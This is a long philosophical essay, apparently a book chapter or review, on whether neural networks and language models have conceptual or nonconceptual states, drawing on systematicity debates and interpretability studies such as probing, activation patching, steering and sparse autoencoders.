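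The higher levels that Beckmann and Queloz describe come closer to this test. At the middle level, a model connects features into facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan with basketball. At the highest level, it replaces a collection of memorised cases with a circuit that implements the principle behind them. Researchers have seen some networks make this change during training. After seeming only to memorise examples for a long time, these networks suddenly generalise well to new ones as their internal complexity falls. Using a concept only in memorised cases would be enough to pass a weak test of inference, but a network has a much better claim to possess the concept if it uses it in a general circuit.

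McDowell's test excludes animals because they cannot state their reasons, but chatbots readily do so. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the written reasoning of some models can be logically invalid even when the answer is right, and that training on nonsensical reasoning can improve performance. A model's stated reasons may therefore have little to do with how it reached its answer. McDowell's test is useful for networks only if we also check that the stated reasons contribute to the judgement.

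### The Generality Constraint and systematicity

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made recombination the basis of a famous objection to neural networks in 1988. People who understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature of thought and language *systematicity*. A symbolic system might represent the first sentence as

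I(a, b, c),

where I stands for introducing and the letters for the three people. It then already has all the parts it needs for I(b, c, a). A network might instead represent each sentence by a separate pattern with no such parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it only by implementing a symbolic system. The second outcome doesn't count against networks having concepts, because a network that implemented a symbolic system would have the separable capacities that Evans required. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection was that psychologists would then learn about the mind from the symbols and not from the network.

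Systematic behaviour is not enough to escape the dilemma. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored all four in a list would handle every combination correctly, but the list would not explain why the system has all four rather than three. Such a system satisfies the weak form of the Generality Constraint but not the strong form, which requires reusable parts.

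Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A designer could add a rule that allows only *a* to come first, and the system would then be unable to represent bRa. But they argue that a symbolic system is systematic by default, and that making it unsystematic takes extra work.

### Lake and Baroni's model and its critics

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. As Goodale and Mascarenhas describe it, each language has four words for coloured discs and three words for operations, such as repeating a colour three times. The model receives some strings with their translations into rows of discs, and must translate a new string. In the main evaluation, one colour word occurs only on its own in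 the examples, but the new string combines it with operations. This is close to what Evans had in mind, since the model has to apply a familiar operation to a colour word it has never seen with that operation.

Lake and Baroni's model matched human accuracy on new instructions and made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version Lake and Baroni described as perfectly systematic. They kept the example strings, generated 100 new strings to translate, and tested each new string with every assignment of colours to words. The model translated 51 strings correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

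In one case, the model could translate a string of the form "red surround red after red thrice", where red is the colour that had occurred only on its own in the examples. It often failed when another colour replaced the first "red". Its accuracy on the altered string ranged from 16% when yellow was the colour that had occurred only on its own to 62% when green was. Changing the order of the examples raised both figures, but a large gap between colours remained. If the model had a separate capacity for each operation, which colour it was should not matter much.

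The model also could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or just once, because the operations in its training had always produced between two and eight discs. This failure concerns learning new operations more than recombining known ones, so it is less relevant to the Generality Constraint than the failures with colours are.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test problems were. Ignoring which words stood for which colours and operations, they found that 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of operations that also appeared in the 100,000 training languages. The model could have memorised these combinations and then matched each word to its meaning. This would still be a modest kind of recombination, but a weaker ability than Lake and Baroni's results seemed to show.

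Woydt and colleagues also ran another of the trained models ten times on each problem. In its three worst languages, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% of the problems correctly. In the worst of these, it tended to confuse the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". Woydt and colleagues think consistent mistakes matter less than erratic ones, because a system that consistently applies the wrong rule is still applying a rule.

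These criticisms are convincing for the models they cover. But Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the new strings, so the claim that people would do better is only a strong suspicion. These results also all come from small transformers trained on one artificial task, so they don't directly measure how well a large language model recombines what it has learned.

Other experiments distinguish two abilities that the word "systematicity" can refer to. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures, even in combinations they have not seen, but do far worse at producing new structures, such as deeper chains of prepositional phrases. Later researchers traced part of that failure to accidental features of the benchmark, and removing these from the training data improved the models'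 performance. Evans's constraint mainly requires the ability the models are good at, since the thought that *a* is G has the same structure as the thought that *a* is F.

### How networks bind things together

Recombination also requires a system to keep track of which items go together. "Anna lives in Lisbon and Ben lives in Oslo" contains the same names as "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Lisbon", so a model that only registered the four names could not tell the sentences apart. Lovering and Pavlick did not test for this ability, because their classes are simple conjunctions, such as "is horizontal and contains ovals", which mean the same thing in either order.

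In 2023 Feng and Steinhardt found that language models can solve some tasks of this kind by adding a vector that works as a tag. In simplified form, the model's representations of the names would be

v(Anna) + t₁, v(Lisbon) + t₁, v(Ben) + t₂, v(Oslo) + t₂.

The shared tag t₁ links Anna with Lisbon, and t₂ links Ben with Oslo. Swapping the tags on the two cities would link Anna with Oslo without changing the part that represents each city. The model therefore uses one representation of Lisbon in different combinations, which brings it much closer to the strong form of the Generality Constraint than a list of memorised sentences would be.

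Millière and Buckner also discuss a study by Y. Wu and colleagues (2025), who trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable can take its value from another. Given "x = 5, y = x, z = y", for example, the model has to trace z back to 5. At first it used shallow shortcuts that depended on particular contents, but it later developed a general method in which some attention heads pass information along the chain, whatever the variables and values are. Tang and colleagues (2025) worked out how a transformer recombines elements in an artificial task, and identified heads that retrieve a function's arguments.

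These findings contradict the claim that networks cannot develop reusable parts. They do not show that a language model has such parts for every topic its text covers, because they come from particular tasks and, in two of the three cases, from models trained for the purpose. A model may well satisfy the strong form of the constraint for variables in programs but not for moral terms or shades of red.

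An all-or-nothing version of the Generality Constraint is too strong. If possessing a concept requires unrestricted recombination with no erratic failures, almost no state of a current network is conceptual. A network's belief-like states would then be as independent of concepts as its perception-like states, unless we refuse to call them belief-like. The state view fails here in the opposite way from how it fails on the discrimination test.

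Peacocke once argued that only a thinker with some concepts can represent anything nonconceptually. On that view, a network that failed the test for every concept would have no perceptual content either. Bermúdez objected that we need such content to explain the behaviour of creatures without language, and Peacocke later changed his mind. Proponents of the state view don't have to settle this if they use a graded test of how widely a network can recombine what each kind of state represents.

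### States that belong to no one's point of view

The definition of concept-dependence requires the subject s that is in the state to also have the concepts. With people, it is usually clear who s is, but for some states it is not.

A person can be in some representational states without having the concepts used to describe what they represent. The states that represent zero-crossings in Marr's theory of vision are one example. Another is the tacit knowledge of grammar that many linguists attribute to speakers, since linguists often state the rules using concepts that the speakers lack. Being unconscious doesn't by itself distinguish these states from beliefs, because an unconscious belief still requires concepts.

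The important feature of these states is their inferential isolation, which is associated with Stephen Stich's 1978 work. A speaker cannot combine a tacit rule of grammar with her other beliefs to draw conclusions. Her early visual states are isolated in the same way. Philosophers call such states *subpersonal* because they belong to a part of the person's cognitive system rather than to her own thinking.

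Vision-language models with a separate encoder have a similar division. The user's question cannot affect the encoder, and the language model receives only what the encoder passes on. The encoder's early states are therefore isolated from most of what the model can do with words. In models without a separate encoder, researchers would have to test whether each state is isolated.

Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller go further and claim that a state has nonconceptual content if and only if the person's knowledge cannot affect it. This is too strong. In an experiment by Hansen and colleagues (2006), people who adjusted the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue. A banana that really was grey still looked yellowish to them, apparently because of what they knew about bananas. But Fiona Macpherson argues that someone without the relevant colour concepts could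 have an experience of the same type. A state's isolation from knowledge is therefore good evidence that it does not depend on concepts, but a state that knowledge affects may also be independent of them.

McDowell denies that subpersonal states literally have content. On his view, it is only "as if" the visual system represented a zero-crossing, because it is people and animals that represent the world. If he is right, neither the state view nor the content view applies to an encoder's early layers, because those layers have no contents to classify.

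One reply is that cognitive scientists routinely ascribe such contents and that their explanations depend on doing so. Tyler Burge, Frances Egan and Bermúdez have each given accounts of subpersonal representation that support this practice. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, extends the case to artificial networks. A grey photograph of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are far too many possible pictures for any system to memorise. He argues that a network can recognise cats only if its internal states reflect the structure of the world, and that such states are legitimate subpersonal representations.

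Poldrack's argument is strong evidence that the states affect what the network does, but McDowell could accept that and still deny that they have content. Yiling Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes a condition they may fail to meet. For the kind of representation that interests Wu, a mistake must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not only in the judgement of an outside observer. A network that corrected its edge detectors when later processing found an inconsistency would come closer to meeting this condition than one that passed the error on. Researchers can look for such correction, so the dispute is not only about the word "content".

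### Layer, network or character

Even if we accept subpersonal content, we still have to decide which subject possesses the concepts. One candidate is a single layer. But a layer cannot by itself use its information in an open-ended range of tasks, so it would fail any demanding test for possessing concepts. Every layer's states would then be concept-independent, including those of late layers that contribute to belief-like behaviour. The state view requires a contrast between concept-dependent and concept-independent states, so a single layer is the wrong subject for it.

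The whole network is a better candidate for possessing a concept. A concept is a lasting ability, and the network's weights are what last from one input to the next. The network might have the concept *red* because of what its later layers can do, while its early visual states would occur with or without that ability. But a network need not behave like a single thinker. In the research on syllogisms, a general circuit and stored knowledge could push the same model toward different conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz likewise say that the "parallel mechanisms" in language models make their understanding very unlike ours. We might have to say that a network has a concept with respect to one of its mechanisms.

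The remaining candidate for possessing the concept is the character the model presents in conversation. A chatbot first learns to predict text and is then trained to answer helpfully, but users can ask it to play other characters. Suppose a user asks it to play a medieval physician who has never heard of bacteria. The physician cannot explain an infection by mentioning bacteria, so he lacks the concept by any test based on conversation. The network may still have the concept, and may even need to use it to keep bacteria out of the physician's answers.

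Researchers who question a chatbot are testing the character it plays, while researchers who remove information from its activations are testing the network. If the network has a state that represents something the character has no concept of, this shows that the state is concept-independent only if the state belongs to the character. If the character is a medieval physician, an encoder's representation of an edge would belong to the physician at most in the way that a representation of a zero-crossing in the visual system belongs to a person who has never heard of one.

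## Whether sentence-like and picture-like formats carry different contents

In companion papers published in 2007, Jerry Fodor and Heck defended the content view by comparing the formats of beliefs and perceptions, rather than by appealing to concepts a perceiver lacks. They held that the vehicles of beliefs are structured like sentences, while those of perceptions are more like pictures or maps, and that this gives beliefs and perceptions different kinds of content. If they are right, researchers could look for the same difference in a network's activations without first agreeing on what it takes for the network to have a concept.

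### Constituents and mere parts

The sentence "John loves Mary" contains the phrase "loves Mary", whose meaning contributes to the meaning of the whole. The words "John loves" also occur in the sentence, but as Toribio explains, Fodor doesn't count them as a constituent because they make no such contribution as a unit. The correct division of a sentence into constituents is its canonical decomposition, and Fodor calls a representation *discursive* if it has one.

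Pictures are *iconic* representations, which have no canonical decomposition. According to Fodor's picture principle, if P is a picture of X, every part of P is a picture of some part of X. No way of cutting up a photograph of three giraffes is the correct one. The photograph also has no negation. It shows three giraffes, a family of giraffes and an odd number of animals, and nothing in it favours one of these descriptions over the others. A viewer needs the concept *giraffe* to describe the scene as containing giraffes, but a camera can take the picture without any concepts. Fodor concludes that icons do not represent things *as* giraffes or *as* three in number, so their content is nonconceptual.

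He thinks experiments show that early vision uses icons. In 1960 George Sperling showed people a grid of twelve letters and digits for a twentieth of a second. They could usually report only about four. But if a tone just after the grid vanished signaled which row to report, they could name nearly everything in that row. They had evidently kept visual information about the whole grid for a moment, but could put only some of it into words before it faded.

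Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, explains another of Fodor's tests, the "item effect". Checking a written list to see whether any member of a department has red hair takes longer when the list is longer. With a group photograph, we could use a filter that passes only reddish light, and the number of people would hardly matter. When people view two random-dot patterns, one with each eye, they see depth where some dots have shifted between the two, and adding dots does not make this harder. Fodor infers that the visual system compares something like two pictures rather than two lists of positions.

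Balog accepts that these experiments reveal information the perceiver has not yet conceptualised, but she doubts they show that this information is iconic. A vehicle might be unlike a sentence and still violate the picture principle. She also points out that a patch of Leonardo's *Last Supper* depicts Judas's eyes only because of the painting around it. On another canvas, the same patch might depict a marking on a snake. According to The Brains Blog's *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (2023), the philosopher Piotr Kozak denies that every part of a picture depicts something and argues that images do have a canonical decomposition.

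### Maps and magnitudes

Heck's argument depends less on the picture principle. Heck notes that nobody's mental map of Boston has a negation, and adds that a map's content does not correspond to any one structured proposition. Even a complete description of the spatial relations on the map could list them in any order, and nothing in the map corresponds to that order. The proposition's structure would therefore explain nothing about how the map works, whereas the structure of a belief's content helps to explain what a person infers from it. Heck concludes that the content of a map is a *spatial distribution*, roughly an arrangement of things in space, and that visual perception has similar content. In *Mapping content*, Schwartz and Fresco (2025) also argue on empirical grounds that the cognitive maps of mammals are nonconceptual, unlike beliefs and desires.

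Printed maps make the contrast with sentences look less sharp. On many maps, a cross stands for a church by convention, and putting the cross at a point is much like applying the predicate "is a church" to that place. People also combine maps with sentences in reasoning. If a map shows only one church in the village, and Anna says she is getting married in the village church, her guests can work out where to go. So a map can have something like constituents even though it has no equivalent of "not" or "or".

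Jacob Beck makes a related argument about analog magnitudes, the approximate representations of number, duration and other quantities that people share with many animals. How easily an animal can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio. A pigeon might represent 20 pecks as fewer than 40, and 22 as fewer than 44, but be unable to represent 20 as fewer than 22. Beck argues that such states do not recombine freely enough to satisfy the Generality Constraint, so their content is not conceptual. Their vehicles may work like the mercury in a thermometer, which rises with the temperature but has no separate symbol for each degree.

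Ned Block argues more broadly in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. One difficulty for such views is that people seem to see at a glance that there are three cups on a table. This appears to require telling one cup from another, which Fodor thinks icons cannot do. Raftopoulos's *Object individuation by iconic content* (2020) addresses this difficulty.

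### Does the argument confuse vehicle and content?

A chess player can record a position by drawing a diagram or by writing down which piece is on which square. The diagram and the list have different formats, but they are correct in exactly the same circumstances. Critics of Fodor and Heck can say that the same may be true of perception and belief, and that inferring a difference in content from a difference in format confuses vehicle with content.

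Heck responds to this objection, which Alex Byrne had raised. Suppose someone has the mental sentences F(a) and G(b). Because the symbols are reusable, she can also form F(b) and G(a), and this seems to explain why her thoughts recombine, whatever kind of content they have. Heck replies that this explanation is incomplete, because being able to form the string F(b) explains being able to think that b is F only if "F" and "b" keep their meanings in the new combination. Heck concludes that explaining what people think and do requires saying what the parts of a representation stand for and how they combine, and proposes to count both as part of the representation's content.

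Toribio defends this inference and calls the objection a "state/content error error". She argues mainly that content is supposed to explain behaviour, and that philosophers on both sides already infer from the structure of thoughts that they have conceptual content. If the inference is legitimate for thought, she sees no reason to reject it for perception. She also argues that structure, unlike concept possession, belongs to the representation itself. Whether a perceiver has the concept *red* concerns the perceiver's relation to a representation and may not affect its content.

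Their reply succeeds against the view that structure is irrelevant to content, but it does not show that every difference in structure is a difference in content. A defender of the state view can explain behaviour by content and format together, as Duhau does with Tybalt's two representations of Romeo. Heck objects that this leaves some of a state's meaning out of its "content". That is a reason not to use the word that way, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "content".

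The chess example suggests that format affects which contents a representation can have. A written list can place a knight "on e4 or f3", while an ordinary diagram has to put it on a particular square. Heck thinks a theory of content should explain such limits, and a spatial distribution explains them better than a proposition does. This is a good reason to treat the contents of maps as spatial distributions, but it isn't conclusive, because a diagram and a list that record the same position are correct in the same cases.

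Accounts of content must also settle which behaviour it has to explain. In the Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small discs looks larger than an equal disc surrounded by large ones. But when people reach for it, they open their fingers to fit its real size. Critics infer that the information guiding the hand is not the content of the experience. Toribio replies that content has to explain why someone chose that disc and decided to pick it up, but not the exact width of her grip. A network may have no experience to compare with its output, but researchers must similarly choose which outputs the content has to explain, since the same activation can affect one output but not another.

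### Early accounts of content in networks

It is unclear where a pattern of activations fits in Fodor's division between two formats. Adrian Cussins, who wrote about earlier neural networks, gave a more direct account. In 1990 he proposed understanding the nonconceptual content of experience in terms of abilities. A cyclist, for instance, might see a gap in the traffic as one she can get through, without any idea of its width in metres. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cussins argued that networks are the natural way to implement this kind of content. On his account, researchers would have to find out what a state enables a system to do before they could infer the state's content from its geometry.

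Paul Churchland started from the fact that each possible pattern of activations in a layer of *n* units is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* describes his view that training turns this space into a map of similarities and differences. In a network that learns to classify faces as male or female, typical male and female faces cluster in separate regions, and ambiguous faces lie near the border. For Churchland, these regions are concepts, and reasoning is the transformation of points in one such map into points in another.

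Heck uses maps as an example of nonconceptual content, whereas Churchland treats concepts themselves as locations on a map. If Churchland is right, perception and thought have the same general format, so format cannot distinguish them.

The two philosophers also mean different things by "map". A map of Boston shows many places at once. In Churchland's account, the map is the whole space of possible activations, and the network's current state is one point in it, like the dot that marks a phone's position. That point need not be picture-like just because the space is orderly.

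### Directions and superposition

Much recent work on language models began with a simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe it as the claim that models represent everything along one-dimensional lines and that each activation is a sum of a few such representations. In symbols, an activation vector is

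x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction and the number fᵢ measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. On any one input, most of these numbers are zero. There can be far more features than dimensions if the directions are nearly at right angles, so that |vᵢ · vⱼ| is small for any two of them. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

A sum of vectors that each stand for something looks more like a sentence than a picture, since each vector can also occur in other sums. But a sum has no order, so by itself it does not record which item plays which role. Models need something extra for that, such as binding tags that link a person to a city. A vector can also be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and one of these is canonical only if the model's later processing uses its terms.

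Engels and colleagues doubted that every representation is one-dimensional. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated so that they are independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or so that the two are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might vary independently. A circle is not reducible because its coordinates satisfy a² + b² = 1, so each restricts the other under any rotation.

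### A circle of weekdays

To look for such features, Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders trained on the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped the learned directions that pointed in similar ways. They then rebuilt the models' activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

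They also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with every combination of seven days and seven intervals. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers trained a probe to read off each day's position, treating day number α as the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Moving this point to the position of another day and replacing the rest of the activation with its average shifted the models' answers towards the correct ones for the new day. In early layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has a similar circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. So a model can have an orderly arrangement of states without being able to reason with them.

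The circle also seemed to be continuous. "Very late on Monday" produced a point a little closer to Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" one closer to Sunday. If intermediate points represented intermediate times, the representation of weekdays would have an analog format.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous circle. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They reproduced the shifts for different times of day, but these were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted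 hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days also did not produce activations in the gaps between days on the circle. For example, "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, rather than along the arc between them.

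Another group had found that the output changes smoothly around the circle, but only by intervening in a late layer, where activations affect the output more directly. Gupta and colleagues also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. The earlier interventions are compatible with this finding. They show that later layers use a point's position to determine which day the prompt mentioned, but not that the model adds days by moving around the circle.

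The evidence for discrete states is also limited. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's outputs for the weekday names, and weekdays are already discrete, so a continuous quantity such as hue might give a different result. Still, a researcher who looked only at the shape would have attributed content to points that apparently have none.

### Counting characters

A better example of a continuous code comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model learns to predict where line breaks will fall in text wrapped to a fixed width. It receives tokens, not visible letters, so it has to estimate how many characters are already on the line. This estimate is perception-like, because the current input drives it and later processing uses it.

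Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first traced which learned features led the model to predict a line break. Some responded to a range of line lengths, such as 35 to 55 characters. A wider search found ten such features with overlapping ranges. The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a long, twisting curve. Such a curve is called a one-dimensional manifold because a single number can specify any point on it.

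A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. So such a probe can succeed even when the representation is not a line.

Removing the six dimensions from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 of a maximum 50 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. When the researchers replaced the activation for 42 with the average activation for other counts, the model's line-break prediction changed to match the substituted count. They also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism. These are relevant to Balog's doubt about whether Fodor's early visual states can misrepresent anything.

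The model uses the count in a more general procedure for determining whether the next word fits on the line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line's width. These heads therefore respond when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so the two quantities remain distinct when their representations are added. A flat boundary then separates most cases in which the word fits from those in which it does not.

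This code is continuous, yet the model can combine it systematically with other information, which we would not expect from Fodor's contrast. A point on the curve has no parts that picture parts of the line of text, so it does not satisfy the picture principle, but it has no subject and predicate either. It is most like one of Beck's analog magnitudes, except that the model can compare it with a wide range of widths.

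There is also no single correct way to divide a representation into parts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same representation both as ten discrete features and as one continuous curve, which the ten features reconstruct closely. The format might seem discursive to someone who looked only at the features and analog to someone who looked at the curve.

### Format and the perception-belief divide

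Format does not seem to separate perception-like states from belief-like ones. If it did, perception-like states would typically have continuous codes, and belief-like states would have recombinable ones. But the count is perception-like and its code is both continuous and recombinable, while the identity of the current word is perception-like and discrete. Engels and colleagues also list earlier studies that found linear codes for latitude, longitude and people's years of birth. A model that names a city's latitude usually relies on what it learned in training, so this graded code carries the sort of information that belief-like states use.

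The same geometry also appears with quite different contents. Gurnee and colleagues point to similar rippling curves for hues, dates and the years of the twentieth century, and show that such curves arise whenever a system packs many ordered values into a few dimensions. Because the curves reflect efficient storage, we can infer little from them about whether a state is a perception or a belief.

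Fodor's picture principle is more likely to hold for images. In a vision-language model, the vector for each image patch at first mainly represents that patch's part of the scene. After attention mixes information across patches, deleting one vector no longer removes just one part of what the model represents. The principle may therefore hold in early layers and gradually fail in later ones, with no definite point at which the model switches to a sentence-like format.

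Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes the mathematical content of a computational state from its cognitive content. An attention head that rotates one curve onto another and multiplies the results can do the same mathematics whether the curves represent characters or dates. Research on format provides evidence mostly about the mathematical content. The cognitive content depends on further facts, such as what causes the state and what the system uses it for.

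### Evidence for a difference in content

Suppose a researcher alters a model's representation of Lyon to place the city 100 kilometres further north, then asks the model for Lyon's distance from Paris, Dijon and Marseille. If the model calculates distances from positions, as someone with a map would, all three answers should change together. If it stores each distance as a separate fact, she could change one without changing the others. This experiment would identify a difference in format that affects later processing, which visualizing the activations alone cannot do.

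Under Heck's proposal, that might be enough for a difference in kind of content. It isn't enough if content is only what makes a state correct or incorrect, because a map and a list of distances can be accurate in the same circumstances. The researcher would also need a situation in which one state is correct and the other is not. For example, probes trained to read Haiku's character count typically missed by about five characters. If the model's later processing also ignored differences that small, its state might represent the line as *about* 42 characters long. That state would be correct for a line of 44 characters, but the sentence "this line has 42 characters" would be false.

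That would still be a difference only in content, since "about 42" and "exactly 42" are both propositions. To establish a difference in *kind*, she would have to show that no assignment of propositions to both states accounts equally well for how the model corrects them, combines them and makes mistakes with them. The comparison would have to make the same information available in both formats. She would also have to confirm that the model produces the intermediate states she relies on, and that these states have the right effects on later processing, which the points between Monday and Tuesday apparently do not.

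## What interpretability methods can show about content and role

Before comparing the contents of two network states, we need reason to think that the states represent anything. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) explains how researchers could test the three usual conditions for representation: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding offers them as building blocks for philosophers with different theories of representation.

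### Three conditions and a wrong verb

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with a language model that has to make verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose researchers think one layer's activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

To test for information, they train a probe on the activations for some sentences and see how well it predicts the subject's number in others. Harding measures the information as

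I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the property (here, grammatical number) and h is the activation. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected prediction loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information. If half the subjects are plural, for example, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number.

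To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove that information, change as little else as they can, and check which verbs the model predicts. If a model that gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% was using number, it should now give the two verbs similar probabilities. If it gives 99% to "was" instead, the researchers have probably disturbed its handling of tense, and the change is not evidence that it was using number.

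To test for misrepresentation, researchers start with a case where the model wrongly chooses a plural verb for a singular subject and the probe decodes "plural" from its activation. They then shift the activation until the probe decodes "singular". If the model now chooses a singular verb, Millière and Buckner say, this is good but not conclusive evidence that misrepresentation caused the original mistake. Harding suggests a similar test for a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb.

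However, the activation was *wrong* only if it was supposed to indicate the subject's number. Millière and Buckner point out that information and use alone cannot establish this, because a state that merely passes on a causal influence could have both. A theory such as teleosemantics has to supply the function, whereas Harding stipulates the task.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its test for representation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. That may be reasonable for deciding only whether a state represents. But a state's content determines when it is correct, so comparing the contents of two states requires asking when each would be wrong.

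### What the methods measure

A probe is trained to predict labels from a network's activations. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the information is available to anything that reads the activations as the probe does. But activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful probe might succeed by working out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which Harding describes, guard against this. They assign labels to words at random. For example, "cat" might always have label 1 and "dog" label 2. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. If a probe design does well on the control task, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

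Even a probe that passes this check only stands in for the network's later layers, which may use the activations differently. It may also have detected a property correlated with the intended one. A probe for plural subjects, for example, could be detecting plural endings. Harding accepts that if researchers cannot change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which property the activations represent. Researchers who use probes to look for states that mark statements as true have the same problem.

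To erase grammatical number from a model's activations, Lasri and colleagues trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated the process with new probes until no linear probe succeeded. Harding notes that a non-linear probe may still find the information, and that the deletions may also remove information about other properties. The damage to agreement is therefore good evidence that the model used something the researchers removed, but not that it used number alone.

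In activation patching, researchers might run a model on "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", copy an activation from the second run into the first, and record whether the next word changes from "is" to "are". If it does, the difference between the two activations affects the choice of verb. To conclude that the activation represents *number*, they must assume that the sentences differ in no other relevant way and that the copied activation represented its own sentence correctly. Harding objects that the second assumption is already about what the activation represents, so patching alone cannot establish content.

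In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations. They might average its activations for cheerful and for gloomy prompts, subtract one average from the other to get a vector v, and then replace an activation h in a new run with

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The result is a change in behaviour, such as more cheerful text. According to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers who do this commonly assume that a concept is a single direction, in a single layer, which stays the same across contexts. Other researchers have criticised these assumptions, and a feature might have no single representation. Successful steering shows that v can push the model towards certain outputs, but not that the model relies on v when nobody is pushing it. A large α can also move the activation far from any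 value the model would produce by itself.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in a large collection of activations and gives out a dictionary of directions vᵢ, together with the strength fᵢ of each direction in each activation. A common training objective is to minimise

‖h − Σ fᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions. Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary, so the directions it contains depend partly on them.

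Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that the dictionaries of directions that sparse autoencoders learn do not give a unique, complete list of a model's basic features. When they added directions from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some of the new directions supplied information that the smaller one had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary, which split a direction for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

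This matters for arguments from format. If researchers treated the entries in a dictionary as the constituents of a state, whether the state had a constituent meaning *Einstein* would depend on which autoencoder they had trained. Similarly, one dictionary might contain a single direction for red and a larger one separate directions for scarlet and crimson, even though the model's states would be equally fine-grained in both cases.

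### When several explanations fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether combining these methods leaves only one account of what each state does, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could separately detect "A but not B" and "B but not A".

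Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 possible mappings onto the network. These mappings passed every test in which the researchers changed an internal state and compared the network's output with the algorithm's. A unit's state might mean "at least one input is 1" under one mapping, but mean something else or play no part under another.

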